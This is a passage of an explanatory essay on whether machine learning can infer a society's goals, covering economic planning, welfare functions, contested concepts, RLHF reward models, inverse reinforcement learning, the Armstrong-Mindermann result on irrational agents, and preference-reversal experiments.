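# Can machine learning discover what a society should aim for when people disagree?

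## What it means to learn a society's goals

Value learning is the training of a system to infer what people value from data about them, instead of writing the goal down by hand. Artificial intelligence researchers took it up because an optimising system searches for whatever action or plan gets the highest score, so its results depend on how good the score is, and "what people want" has proved very hard to write as a score. The method is already commonly used to infer one person's taste in films, but a society is harder because people disagree about what a good one looks like. Some of its goals are contested, meaning that informed people still disagree about them after agreeing on the facts. Whether a system trained on choices, votes, ratings or writing could discover what such a society should aim for depends on what "learning a goal" means, and the phrase covers several different achievements.

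### The planner's missing objective

Economists faced this difficulty long before machine learning researchers did. In the mid-twentieth century, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich and the American George Dantzig each found ways to compute the best use of limited resources. The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization* recounts that Dantzig's algorithm could solve a planning problem, provided that somebody set a precise goal as its "objective function", the quantity the calculation maximizes.

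The statistician Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, asked what a planning office would have needed to run a whole economy this way. In Kantorovich's version, the objective is a weighted sum of everything the economy produces, and the weights set how much of one good is worth giving up for another. Suppose a factory can turn the same cotton into 9,000 nappies and 3,000 towels, or into 3,000 nappies and 9,000 towels. If a towel counts for two nappies, the plan with more nappies scores 15,000 and the plan with more towels scores 21,000. If a nappy counts for two towels, the scores are reversed. Planners could know everything about the looms and the cotton and still have no reason to prefer either weighting.

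Most of Shalizi's essay concerns computing time, which is a real obstacle. With the best methods he knew of, a problem with a thousand times as many variables could take some 30 billion times as long. Better hardware and algorithms reduce that time, but they don't help planners choose the weights. Kantorovich avoided setting weights by having the planners fix the proportions of goods in advance, say three nappies to every towel, and then produce as much as possible in that ratio, but the planners still had to choose the ratio. A firm can use profit instead, but a whole economy can't, because profit is a claim on what others produce and an economy has no use for claims on itself. Even a dictator couldn't supply the weights, since no single person has real preferences among millions of products and his office would have to make most of them up.

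A trained model is in the same position as the planning office. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs score well on a measure the developers picked, and more computing power raises that score.

Learning a society's goals is a different problem from the one raised in the best-known argument against central planning, though the two are easily confused. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, granted that planning would be a matter of pure logic for anyone who had all the relevant information, full knowledge of the available means and "a given system of preferences". But he denied that any single mind could have the information. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a central office loses it when it combines such details into statistics.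 Hayek argued that prices handle this knowledge better. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise on it, and few of them need to know whether a mine has closed or a new use for tin has appeared.

That argument is about scattered knowledge of circumstances. Cheap sensors and large models may or may not weaken it, but either way, people would still disagree about ends. Hayek added that only individuals know how important their various ends are to them, so the scattered knowledge includes preferences. But a planner who knew every citizen's preferences would still have to reconcile the ones that conflict.

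One might answer that prices make agreement on ends unnecessary, because each buyer pursues her own. I don't

 need to share your reasons for wanting tin, the thought runs, in order to sell you some. Shalizi's reply is that a market registers only demand with money behind it, so the whims of the rich outweigh the needs of the poor. A market, too, weights people against one another, even if nobody sat down to choose the weights.

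### From stating the objective to learning it

Economists call the missing object a social welfare function: a formula that turns how well each person fares into one score for the whole society. It goes back to Burk (1938), in *A Reformulation of Certain Aspects of Welfare Economics*, whose author took the name Abram Bergson, and The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics credits Paul Samuelson with elaborating it in 1947. In a memoir of his friend, Samuelson, in *Abram Bergson*, gave him the credit for separating ethical value judgements from empirical relations that one can test. Bergson's own notion was wider than the formula above, since it also left room for creeds built on duty. A society might vote unanimously for a fair military draft, to take Samuelson's example, though not one young voter would volunteer. What the function does not do is pick the creed. (Samuelson also complained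 that non-specialists took Kenneth Arrow's later theorem about voting rules for a proof that no such function could exist.)

In Samuelson's view, society supplies the value judgements behind a welfare function, and economists work out their consequences. Manski (2025) argues in *What is the General Welfare?* that society has not supplied those judgements. The United States Constitution, for example, commits the country to promoting the "general Welfare" but does not define it. Economists therefore hypothesise welfare functions, based partly on guesses about what society values, partly on studies of what people prefer, and partly on what keeps the mathematics manageable. Manski worries that these functions are often far from people's actual preferences, and that some researchers choose a function to justify a policy they already favour.

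Value learning is appealing because it promises to replace guesses with data. A 2016 article in Slate quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's hope that, so far as behaviour reveals our values, a machine could learn most of them, and his suggestion that machines should lean towards doing nothing where values conflict. The article objected that engineering cannot settle whose values count, and pointed to how little supporters of Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders agree on. Russell's suggestion may suit a household robot, but it works less well in public policy. If a government does nothing about schools in an epidemic, they stay open, which is what one side wanted.

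### One policy, three questions

In an extension of that case, a government has to decide whether to close schools for eight weeks, and a system has accurately learned what closure would mean to each of a hundred citizens. The example also makes the strong assumption that everyone's gains and losses can be measured on a single scale. Sixty people would each lose one unit from closure, and the other forty, mostly old or ill, would each gain three.

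The descriptive question, what individuals value, is now fully answered, but the aggregative question, what ranking results from combining their values, is still open. Its answer depends on the aggregation rule, the method for turning many people's preferences into one ranking. A majority vote keeps the schools open by sixty to forty, while adding up gains and losses closes them, with a gain of 120 against a loss of 60. Allowing only changes that harm nobody wouldn't settle the choice, since each option leaves somebody worse off than the other would. Both options are what economists call Pareto optima, arrangements in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, point out that there are generally many such optima and that choosing among them is the question of fairness.

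Now suppose all hundred citizens accept adding up, so closure wins. The normative question of what the society ought to pursue is still open. Someone may object that the hundred included no children, who would miss the lessons. Someone else may say that much of the measured gain is relief from a mistaken fear, or that a state must not withhold schooling from a child whatever the sum. These are claims about what should count, and the step from "is" to "ought" can't be derived from a record of what people value. A convinced democrat can reply that a society ought to do whatever its members prefer under a rule they accept. That is a respectable position, but it is also a normative claim that can't be derived from the hundred files.

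Conversely, a minister may feel certain that policy should protect those who stand to lose most, but not know who they are or what they would want.

### Facts, interests and values

People who argue over school closures are often arguing about different things. Some disagree about a question of fact, whether closures slow the disease, which evidence could in principle settle. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), a paper on policy choice under uncertainty, separates what constitutes social welfare from what anyone knows about a policy's consequences. Much public disagreement comes from confusing the two.

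Other people agree on the facts but disagree because they stand to gain or lose different things. A nurse who cannot work from home needs the schools open, while her neighbour with weak lungs needs them shut. Each might take the other's position if their circumstances were swapped. This is a disagreement about interests, which a bargain can sometimes settle. If the nurse's childcare is paid for, she may stop objecting to the schools being shut.

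Some people who have no children, are not ill and agree on the epidemiology still disagree about how many weeks of schooling it is right to give up to prevent one death. Their disagreement is about values, and neither a better study nor a side payment is likely to end it.

Differences in factual beliefs, interests and values are hard to separate in practice. Kloumann and Tygert observe that people who benefit from unequal outcomes often argue for equal treatment, while those who benefit from unequal treatment often argue for equal outcomes, so an appeal to principle may reflect self-interest. This makes it hard to train a learning system on votes, because the same vote for closure could come from a false belief about the virus, a chest condition or a conviction about the worth of a life.

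In some disagreements about values, people also disagree about what the terms mean. The philosopher Gallie (1956) described this in *Essentially Contested Concepts*. People who dispute whether a picture is painted in oils agree on what "painted in oils" means, but people who dispute whether it is a work of art may never agree on what makes something a work of art. Gallie illustrated this with an invented championship in a game rather like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction, another on spin. Each team's supporters sincerely call it "the champions" because they think it plays the game best. They are all talking about the same game, since every throw needs some speed and some direction, but they weigh its parts differently.

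Gallie's conditions for such a concept follow the example closely. People use the word to praise an achievement that has several parts, and they can rank those parts differently without absurdity. Changing circumstances can alter what counts as the achievement in ways that nobody can predict. Each side also knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs. A merely confused concept could also meet these conditions, so Gallie added two more. The rivals must all acknowledge the authority of an original exemplar, and it must be plausible that their competition helps sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

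Fairness is a good candidate for an essentially contested concept. Gallie's closest example is social justice, which he thought people understood in two ways, one based on merit and the other on co-operation to secure a decent life for everyone who takes part. Suppose the schools do close and a city has a thousand laptops to lend. A lottery would treat every pupil alike, lending to pupils with no computer at home would even out results, and lending to the hardest workers would reward merit. Each proposal has supporters who call it the fair one, and all of them are using the word correctly. Fairness meets the exemplar condition only loosely, since it is hard to name an original that everybody defers to, but Gallie accepted a similarly loose fit for art.

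Giving separate names to different ideas of fairness would do little to settle the laptop case. People could agree to say "fair by need" and "fair by merit", but they would still have to decide who gets the thousand laptops. Gallie took seriously the objection that "fair" covers two or three separate ideas and that the dispute would vanish if people named them separately. His appeal to a shared exemplar is meant to answer it.

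If Gallie is right, a model trained on how people use the word "fair" could succeed completely at the descriptive task and yield only an accurate description of a dispute. Averaging the rival uses might produce one that nobody holds. Gallie also thought that a person's proper use of a contested concept in one situation was no sure guide to how that person would properly use it in the next, so a close fit to past judgements is less reassuring for "fair" than for "painted in oils". He wrote that such disputes may have no resolution and still be "sustained by perfectly respectable arguments and evidence", so these difficulties don't justify treating the disagreement as noise.

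### What a model learns from

A model is trained on records of what people did, not on their values directly. Training adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts those records well.

Observed choices are things people do for their own reasons, such as keeping a child at home before any order requires it. They are informative because the chooser gives something up, but they also reflect the chooser's constraints. A parent who cannot miss a shift sends her child to school no matter how worried she is. Choices can also contradict what people say they believe. Samuelson tells of a libertarian economist who thought traffic lights were tyrannical, yet drove to work by a longer route that had them. Samuelson concluded that the man's instincts were wiser than his conscious beliefs. A defender could say that the man objected to the lights on principle and chose the route for his own safety.

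In a pairwise comparison, people see two options and say which is better. In a rating, they give a number, say from one to five, which provides more information if everyone uses the scale the same way, but they may not. Votes usually count equally, and a simple ballot doesn't record how strongly voters feel. In all three methods, whoever writes the questions also chooses the options people judge. Text is far more plentiful, but most of it wasn't written in answer to a question, and it mixes sincere opinion with advocacy, quotation and fiction. The Slate article asked whether a machine that learned from cultural products would learn about American race relations from *The Birth of a Nation*, a film that glorifies the Ku Klux Klan.

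Pairwise comparisons matter most for current practice, because a simple formula turns them into scores. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. Give option A a score *a* and option B a score *b*. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

where e is the constant 2.718. Let A be a two-week school closure with a score of 2 and B an eight-week closure with a score of 1. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, so the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or roughly 73 per cent. Training runs the calculation backwards: if 73 of 100 comparisons favour the short closure, the fitted scores lie about one unit apart. Only the gap matters, since adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Scores also yield predictions about pairs that nobody has judged. If no closure at all has a score of 0, the formula predicts that 88 per cent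 of comparisons would favour two weeks over none. That prediction is only as good as the assumption behind it, which is that all the options sit on a single line from worse to better.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn language models into chatbots, depends on this step. People compare pairs of answers to the same request. Developers use these comparisons, commonly with the Bradley-Terry formula, to fit a reward model, which scores answers by how much it predicts people will prefer them. They then train the language model to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The reward model serves the same purpose as the planner's weights on nappies and towels, but it is learned from people's comparisons.

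Those comparisons may come from one person or from many. A single evaluator who wavers and picks the short closure 73 times in 100 produces a gap of about one unit. A hundred evaluators who never waver produce the same gap if 73 are firmly for the short closure and 27 are just as firmly against it.

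## Inferring a person's values from behaviour

A system has to learn one person's values before it can combine the values of many. Suppose a system has watched a smoker, Ruth, for so long that it can predict everything she does. Ruth smokes after dinner. Every New Year's Day she throws her cigarettes away, and by the fourth of January she has bought another packet. The system still has to work out whether helping her means fetching the cigarettes or hiding them.

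### From actions to a reward function

The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this rule and searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total score. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the inverse method to a paper that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, and show that economists had been working on nearly the same problem since the 1980s.

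To infer what drivers value, for example, an analyst first describes the roads as a set of situations (junctions), actions (turns) and consequences (where each turn leads). She collects records of trips and lists features that drivers might care about, such as minutes, miles and hills. She then assumes that a driver's reward is a weighted sum of those features and tries to learn the weights.

Inferring the weights in a driver's reward from trip records requires an assumption about how drivers choose a route based on that reward. Ng and Russell assumed that the driver takes the best route available, and they looked for the weights under which the actual route beats the alternatives by the widest margin. They needed the margin because a reward of zero for everything makes all routes equally good, and so fits any trip.

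Real drivers sometimes take a worse road, and the list of features always leaves something out. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues replaced perfect choice with noisy choice. Many patterns of driving would match the recorded averages for minutes, miles and hills, and their maximum-entropy method picks the most random of them, so that the analyst assumes no more than the records require. In the version now standard, the probability that a driver takes action *a* is

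P(*a*) = e^*Q(a)* / Σ e^*Q(b)*

where the sum runs over every available action *b*, and *Q* is an action's immediate reward plus the value of whatever it leads to later. With only two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. A computer guesses some weights, works out how a driver with those weights would travel, and compares the result with the records. If real drivers climb fewer hills than the simulated ones, it lowers the weight on hills and tries again until the averages match.

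The method has predicted drivers' routes well. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart's team used it on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes in trips held back for testing. Google Maps applied it to 110 million trips, with a reward function of 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent on its own measure. But driving is a favourable case, because drivers' mistakes are small and few people dispute what a good trip is. Ruth's case is harder, because the system lacks the information to determine whether her smoking is a mistake.

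### A machine that stays uncertain

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should begin uncertain what those preferences are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of evidence about them. He, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others had given the idea a mathematical form in 2016, as a game in which a person and a machine share one payoff but only the person knows what it is.

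Uncertainty about what a person wants gives the machine a reason to ask. Suppose it is deciding whether to throw away Ruth's cigarettes. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that she would welcome this, which would have a value of 10 to her, and a 30 per cent chance that she would hate it, which would have a value of −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 4. Asking first, and acting only if she agrees, has an expected value of 7. If the machine were already certain that she would welcome it, it would gain nothing by asking.

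The extra 3 units depend on Ruth's answer reflecting what she wants. If the machine believes that she says no only because she is addicted, it learns nothing from her refusal and may as well go ahead. An uncertain machine therefore still needs an account of how her values produce her words and actions.

In the book, Russell also goes beyond his earlier suggestion of doing nothing where people's preferences conflict. He favours a broadly utilitarian approach, in which the machine adds people's preferences together, and he discusses at length how hard it is to compare one person's gains with another's. Ruth's behaviour could not confirm or refute this proposal about how to combine preferences.

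### Ambiguities that more observation can remove

Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits more than one reward function. For example, doubling the score a driver gives each route leaves her best route unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless for one person because her ranking of the options stays the same.

A subtler ambiguity is that two rewards can produce the same behaviour now but different behaviour when circumstances change. Suppose a commuter turns left to reach a bridge on her way to work. If we add five points to her reward for turning left and subtract five when she drives off the bridge, the changes cancel and she behaves as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the general theorem that behaviour determines the reward only up to adjustments of this kind, even when the analyst knows how the person plans. But if roadworks send the left turn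 somewhere else, she still gains five points for turning left and never loses them, so the best route may differ under the original and adjusted rewards.

Watching Ruth under both road layouts helps to show which reward was right. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant. But the proof assumes that the analyst knows how the person turns rewards into actions. Nobody knows this about Ruth, and watching her in more situations would not tell us.

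### Any reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what happens when both her values and her way of acting on them are unknown. They call the process that turns values into actions the planner. It includes all of a person's skill, bias, forgetfulness and weakness of will. If *R* is her reward function, *p* her planner and π her policy, meaning what she does in every situation, then

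*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees only π and wants to recover *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the best case for the observer, in which it knows π and the environment perfectly and could learn nothing more by watching.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof pairs any reward function, even one that rewards Ruth most for standing in the rain, with a planner that produces her actual behaviour whatever reward it receives. The pair predicts her behaviour perfectly. They call the proof trivial, but it means that her behaviour alone cannot rule out any account of her values.

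They then single out three simple pairs, which they call degenerate. Each predicts everything Ruth does, including the January ritual.

| Reading of Ruth | Her reward | Her planner | What a machine serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent lover of smoking | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate score | Bring her cigarettes after dinner |
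| Self-defeating hater of smoking | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate score | Hide them |
| Creature of habit | 0 for everything | Does what Ruth does, whatever the reward | Nothing in particular, since all outcomes score the same |

Ruth smokes a cigarette after dinner, throws the packet away on 1 January and gets a new one by the fourth. Her behaviour fits three different accounts of her values. If she loves smoking and is competent at getting what she wants, she wanted to do each of these things when she did it. If she hates smoking and always acts against her own wishes, she disliked doing all three. If she acts only from habit, she has no values for anyone to serve.

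Most people would interpret Ruth's behaviour in a fourth way, which is that she would rather stop but gives in to her craving after dinner. This interpretation also predicts everything she does, so the evidence doesn't favour it over the other three.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right reading

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's two authors, compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. Both theories give the same predictions, so physicists lose nothing by being unable to separate them by experiment. With Ruth, the choice matters even though the predictions are identical, because a machine acts on the values it attributes to her.

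Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Suppose the shortest program for Ruth's behaviour takes 10,000 bits. Any planner and reward that fit her cannot be much shorter, because applying one to the other produces the behaviour. To build the creature of habit, a programmer takes the 10,000-bit program and adds an instruction to ignore the reward. To build the competent lover, she adds an instruction to score an action 1 if the program would choose it and 0 otherwise. If each addition takes 50 bits, each of these degenerate pairs takes about 10,050 bits, close to the minimum.

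The reading most people would accept needs more information, because it must specify how strong the craving is, when it overcomes Ruth and which of her other choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would need to include that difference and thousands like it. If the realistic reading of Ruth takes 12,000 bits to describe, a rule that halves a theory's probability for every extra bit makes that reading far less probable than the degenerate ones.

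Nobody believes in the degenerate pairs, so they could be excluded by hand, but a rival that is harder to exclude would remain. It is the realistic planner and reward with a minus sign in front of both. In this version, Ruth wants to go on smoking, but her mind generally works against her wishes. That is why she throws the packet away in January, and the cigarette after dinner is a lapse in which she gets what she wants. The two minus signs cancel, so her behaviour is the same, and they add only a few bits to the program. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

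A cautious machine might look for a plan that does tolerably well under every reading of Ruth's behaviour. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that such caution achieves little in the worst case, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply their theorem. Regret is the gap between the best the machine could have done for Ruth and what it did. For any plan, there is some reward function under which the regret is at least half the largest possible.

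The reversed pair shows why the figure is a half. Suppose the machine's plans are worth anything from −10 to +10 to Ruth, and it picks one worth *x*. Its regret is 10 − *x*. If her values are the opposite, the same plan is worth −*x* and the best is still worth 10, so the regret is 10 + *x*. The two regrets add up to 20, the largest regret possible, so at least one is 10 or more, which is half the largest possible regret. This is a bound on the worst case. A machine may do better for a real smoker, but an observer who assumes nothing about planners cannot rule out a regret this large.

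### How solid the result is

The claims about simplicity depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the realistic reading of Ruth is the single character "0" and every other reading takes millions of bits. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as finding the highest score or reversing a sign take little code. They have no general definition of a reasonable language, and describe finding one as a long-standing open problem.

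This is a gap in the mathematics, but it does little to help anyone hoping to learn values from behaviour alone, because a designer who chose the special language would already have to know the right interpretation of Ruth's behaviour. The reversed pair is also hard to avoid, since it needs only a language in which a minus sign takes few symbols.

The claim that realistic readings are complex is weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, supported by the variety of human judgements about rationality and the failure of many attempts to find a simple rule. NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* in 2018, published the referees' reports. One referee objected that the submitted draft assumed a large gap in complexity without justifying it, and that the gap had to exceed a constant that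 nobody had bounded. In the example above, the realistic reading would be simpler than the degenerate ones if the additions took 3,000 bits instead of 50. The referee found the authors' reply convincing and raised the paper's score, but still thought the regret theorem added little to Everitt's. Another referee complained that the paper contained no experiment with people.

An experiment would help measure how often ordinary methods infer people's values wrongly, but it could not refute the theorem about planners and rewards. If the conjecture failed and the realistic reading turned out to be about as simple as the others, we still could not use simplicity to choose among them.

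Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs if planners can take a reward's program as input. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that it would admit others. These would treat Ruth as acting from habit in half of her life, and as valuing whatever she does and doing it competently in the other half.

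A more promising route is to look beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She may want Bob's money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his confidence shows a stronger hand. If we could read the decision procedure in her brain, we might see whether she was studying the cards or Bob. We would still need to know what the parts of that procedure represented, and working that out requires further assumptions.

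### Supplying a model of people's mistakes

The observer lacks a normative assumption, a premise about what is good or what counts as a mistake that it cannot derive from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann link this to Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. Their theorem does not establish how strong such assumptions need to be, and they hope that a few modest ones would be enough to infer a person's values from data.

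The noisy-choice formula already contains an assumption about how choices relate to values. Suppose Ruth smokes after 88 dinners in 100. The formula implies that she values smoking 2 points more than abstaining if she tends to choose what she values more, and 2 points less if she tends to choose what she values less. Researchers rule out the second answer by assuming that the number describing her rationality can't be negative. This is sensible, and most people would accept it without noticing, but it can't be inferred from Ruth's choices alone.

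Researchers can also model known biases. People often discount the future hyperbolically, which means that a reward *t* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kt*) of its full value, where *k* sets how steeply they discount. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone who pays 1 to join a gym, suffers 16 if she exercises one step later, and gains 30 one step after that. With *k* = 1, the whole plan looks worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 on the first day, so she joins. After she joins, exercising looks worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home. Ruth's January resolution may have the same structure.

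A system with this model can explain why she joins and then doesn't go, but it still can't determine which decision to help her carry out. Skalse and Abate point out that "best" no longer has a single meaning when preferences reverse over time. They also prove that such a person's behaviour generally leaves her reward too ambiguous to identify the right course of action, even when the observer models her discounting correctly.

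In practice, the model of how a person's values lead to her behaviour will also be wrong in places. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined the three most common models of how people act on rewards. In all three, a slight error about how a person discounts the future, or about what she thinks her actions will lead to, can make the inferred reward badly wrong. They cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which better models reduced the errors, so research on human psychology helps.

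Another approach is to learn people's mistakes from examples in which the goal is known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples paired with the correct rewards. It came close to the maximum score on an earlier test with flawed behaviour, and on robot tasks it inferred goals from arbitrarily bad demonstrations. This is good evidence that a system can learn biases without anyone describing them.

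The method works only if somebody provides the correct rewards for the training data and the people it later observes err in the same ways as those it trained on. An experimenter can set the reward by telling a volunteer to reach for the red block, and then record his mistakes, but nobody can assign Ruth her attitude to smoking. Researchers could train on former smokers who say they are glad they stopped, but they would then be assuming that people judge better after quitting than before. Schwarzer and colleagues agree with Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone is not enough, and present their labelled data as a way to supply the missing information.

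### What the results of 2026 change

Two papers from 2026 study people who are still finding out what works for them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) considers a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. It first assumes only that her choices improve, so that her average regret shrinks towards zero. It proves that an observer can then learn which genre suits her best by assuming that she values only what she chose last. This is close to the competent-lover reading, and it works here because the paper has assumed that she becomes competent.

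The observer cannot generally learn how much she likes the other genres. Any method of estimating her full reward function will keep making large errors on some viewer who fits the assumption. If the researchers instead assume that she follows the noisy-choice formula and that her own estimates become accurate, they can recover her scores by counting her choices, once they fix the total. This stronger assumption makes it possible to measure strength of preference, which decided the school-closure case when the government added up gains and losses.

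The other paper deals with people who misperceive results. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer who sees only choices cannot detect certain fixed biases. Suppose Ruth tries several remedies for her craving, and herbal tea works on 40 per cent of evenings. She notices every success but mistakes half of the failures for successes, so the tea seems to her to work on 70 per cent of evenings. If she misjudges the other remedies in the same way, her choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of a person who perceives results accurately and for whom each remedy really works as often as Ruth thinks. No method that uses only the choices can tell the two people apart better than chance, however many choices are observed.

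Biechy and colleagues also show how an observer might do better by intervening. People with confirmation bias discount evidence against what they already believe. If the observer makes the tea fail many evenings in a row, an accurate person gives it up, while a biased person who is sufficiently convinced that it works carries on. Under the paper's assumptions, the observer can tell the two apart as reliably as they like with a long enough run of failures. The test can fail for fixed biases, and the authors leave open whether watching alone could ever reveal confirmation bias.

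This weakens Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion for one class of errors. The observer must be able to interfere with outcomes and start with a description of how a biased and an unbiased person would each respond. The bias also concerns a question of fact, whether the tea worked. There is no similar fact for checking whether Ruth is right to want a cigarette. On values, the 2026 results mostly restate the older conclusion in more detail, showing how much each added assumption lets an observer learn.

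### Asking people, and reading one another

Formally, Ruth's ability to talk doesn't help us infer her values, because speaking is one of the things she does and a policy covers all of it. If she says that she wants to stop smoking, it seems perverse to keep studying her dinners, but the same rival explanations also fit her words. The self-defeating hater says the opposite of what would serve her, and the creature of habit says the words out of habit.

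Speech helps a great deal in practice, because the modest assumption that people usually mean what they say is enough to rule out the degenerate readings. Schwarzer and colleagues treat gestures similarly, as signs of a goal instead of attempts to reach it. The difficulty returns when Ruth tells her doctor that she wants to stop and tells her husband after dinner to leave her alone. Somebody has to decide which statement reflects her values. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can vary with the order of the questions, and in some cases people may have no settled preference.

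People also recognise one another's mistakes easily, and often agree about them. Most of Ruth's friends would say that she wants to stop and keeps failing. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share normative assumptions, since their theorem applies to human observers too. If they are right, a system could use the same assumptions. This is the best reply to their result, and it makes learning one person's values look feasible wherever the people around her agree about what counts as a mistake.

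People agree less consistently than Ruth's case suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which of two gambles it was rational to take. A reader commenting on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* shows how such judgements could affect the values a system infers. It might conclude that a coffee drinker doesn't really want coffee and drinks it out of some weakness. By similar reasoning, it might conclude that people really want heroin, since they would seek more after trying it, and that refusing to try it is a mistake.

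Hardly anyone would accept the conclusion about heroin, so shared assumptions settle that case, but they help less when people disagree about goals. A parent who keeps a healthy child at home long after the schools reopen may be overestimating the risk, or she may care more than her neighbours do about a small risk. The neighbours will probably disagree about which is true. If the designers of a learning system treat her caution as a mistake, the system will record her as someone who wants the schools open.

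## When a person has no settled preference

If someone asks Helen, the cautious parent, how many weeks of school she would give up to make an infection slightly less likely, she may have no answer, even privately. The neighbours who argue about her may therefore be wrong to assume that one of them is right.

Helen's preference is hidden if she prefers one option but the observer doesn't know which. Better data, or a better account of her mistakes, may then reveal it. Her preference is indeterminate if there is no fact about which option she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and rewards concerned hidden preferences. It assumed that Ruth had some attitude to smoking that an observer couldn't identify from her behaviour. A system that treats an indeterminate preference as a hidden one will still produce a number for Helen, and users won't be able to tell it from a number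 that represents an actual preference.

### Preferences that depend on the question

The best-known evidence that asking about a preference can help to create it comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male undergraduates pairs of imaginary bets that would pay about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Each student picked the bet in each pair that he would rather play. After about an hour of other work, he saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which he would sell each.

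If a student's choices and prices came from a single ranking, he would ask a higher price for the bet he had picked. The students picked the safer bet about half the time, and in 83 per cent of those cases they then put a higher price on the riskier one. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they picked the safer bet. When students picked the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only 6 per cent of the time.

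Random choices could produce much of this pattern, since the students priced the riskier bet higher in 88 per cent of cases overall. But the students didn't feel that they were choosing at random. On a scale from 1 for a slight preference to 4 for a very strong one, their choices averaged 2.94, and they felt just as strongly about the choices that their prices later contradicted as about the rest. In a smaller experiment with real winnings, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for each choice three times and urged the students to think again before the last. The students' prices still contradicted 56 per cent of their choices of the safer bet. One student chose the safer bet of a pair all three times, but priced it at 400 points each time and the other at 500, 650 and 550. In an interview afterwards, he told Lichtenstein and Slovic that he was satisfied with his answers.

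Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the effect by suggesting that people who set a price start from the prize and adjust downwards, usually by too little, so a $16 prize produces a high price. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point. The effect also appeared in a Las Vegas casino, where Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, had 44 visitors play with their own money. The players picked the safer of two favourable bets 229 times, and 185 of those times they priced the other bet higher. They also faced bets that would lose money on average, and for these their prices showed too strong an aversion to the riskier bet. That counts against the suspicion that gamblers ask high prices just to keep playing.

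The players may still have had a preference before anyone asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote in 1972 that shortcuts in judgement can do an injustice to a person's "underlying system of values", which suggests a hidden preference. But anyone who takes that view has to decide whether choosing or pricing better reveals those values, and neither looks neutral. In another of the 1971 experiments, the amounts people could lose affected only their choices, and the amounts they could win affected only their prices. A town might get one ranking of a flood wall and a clinic by asking residents what they would pay for each, and the opposite ranking by asking them to choose between the two.

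### Neither better, worse nor equal

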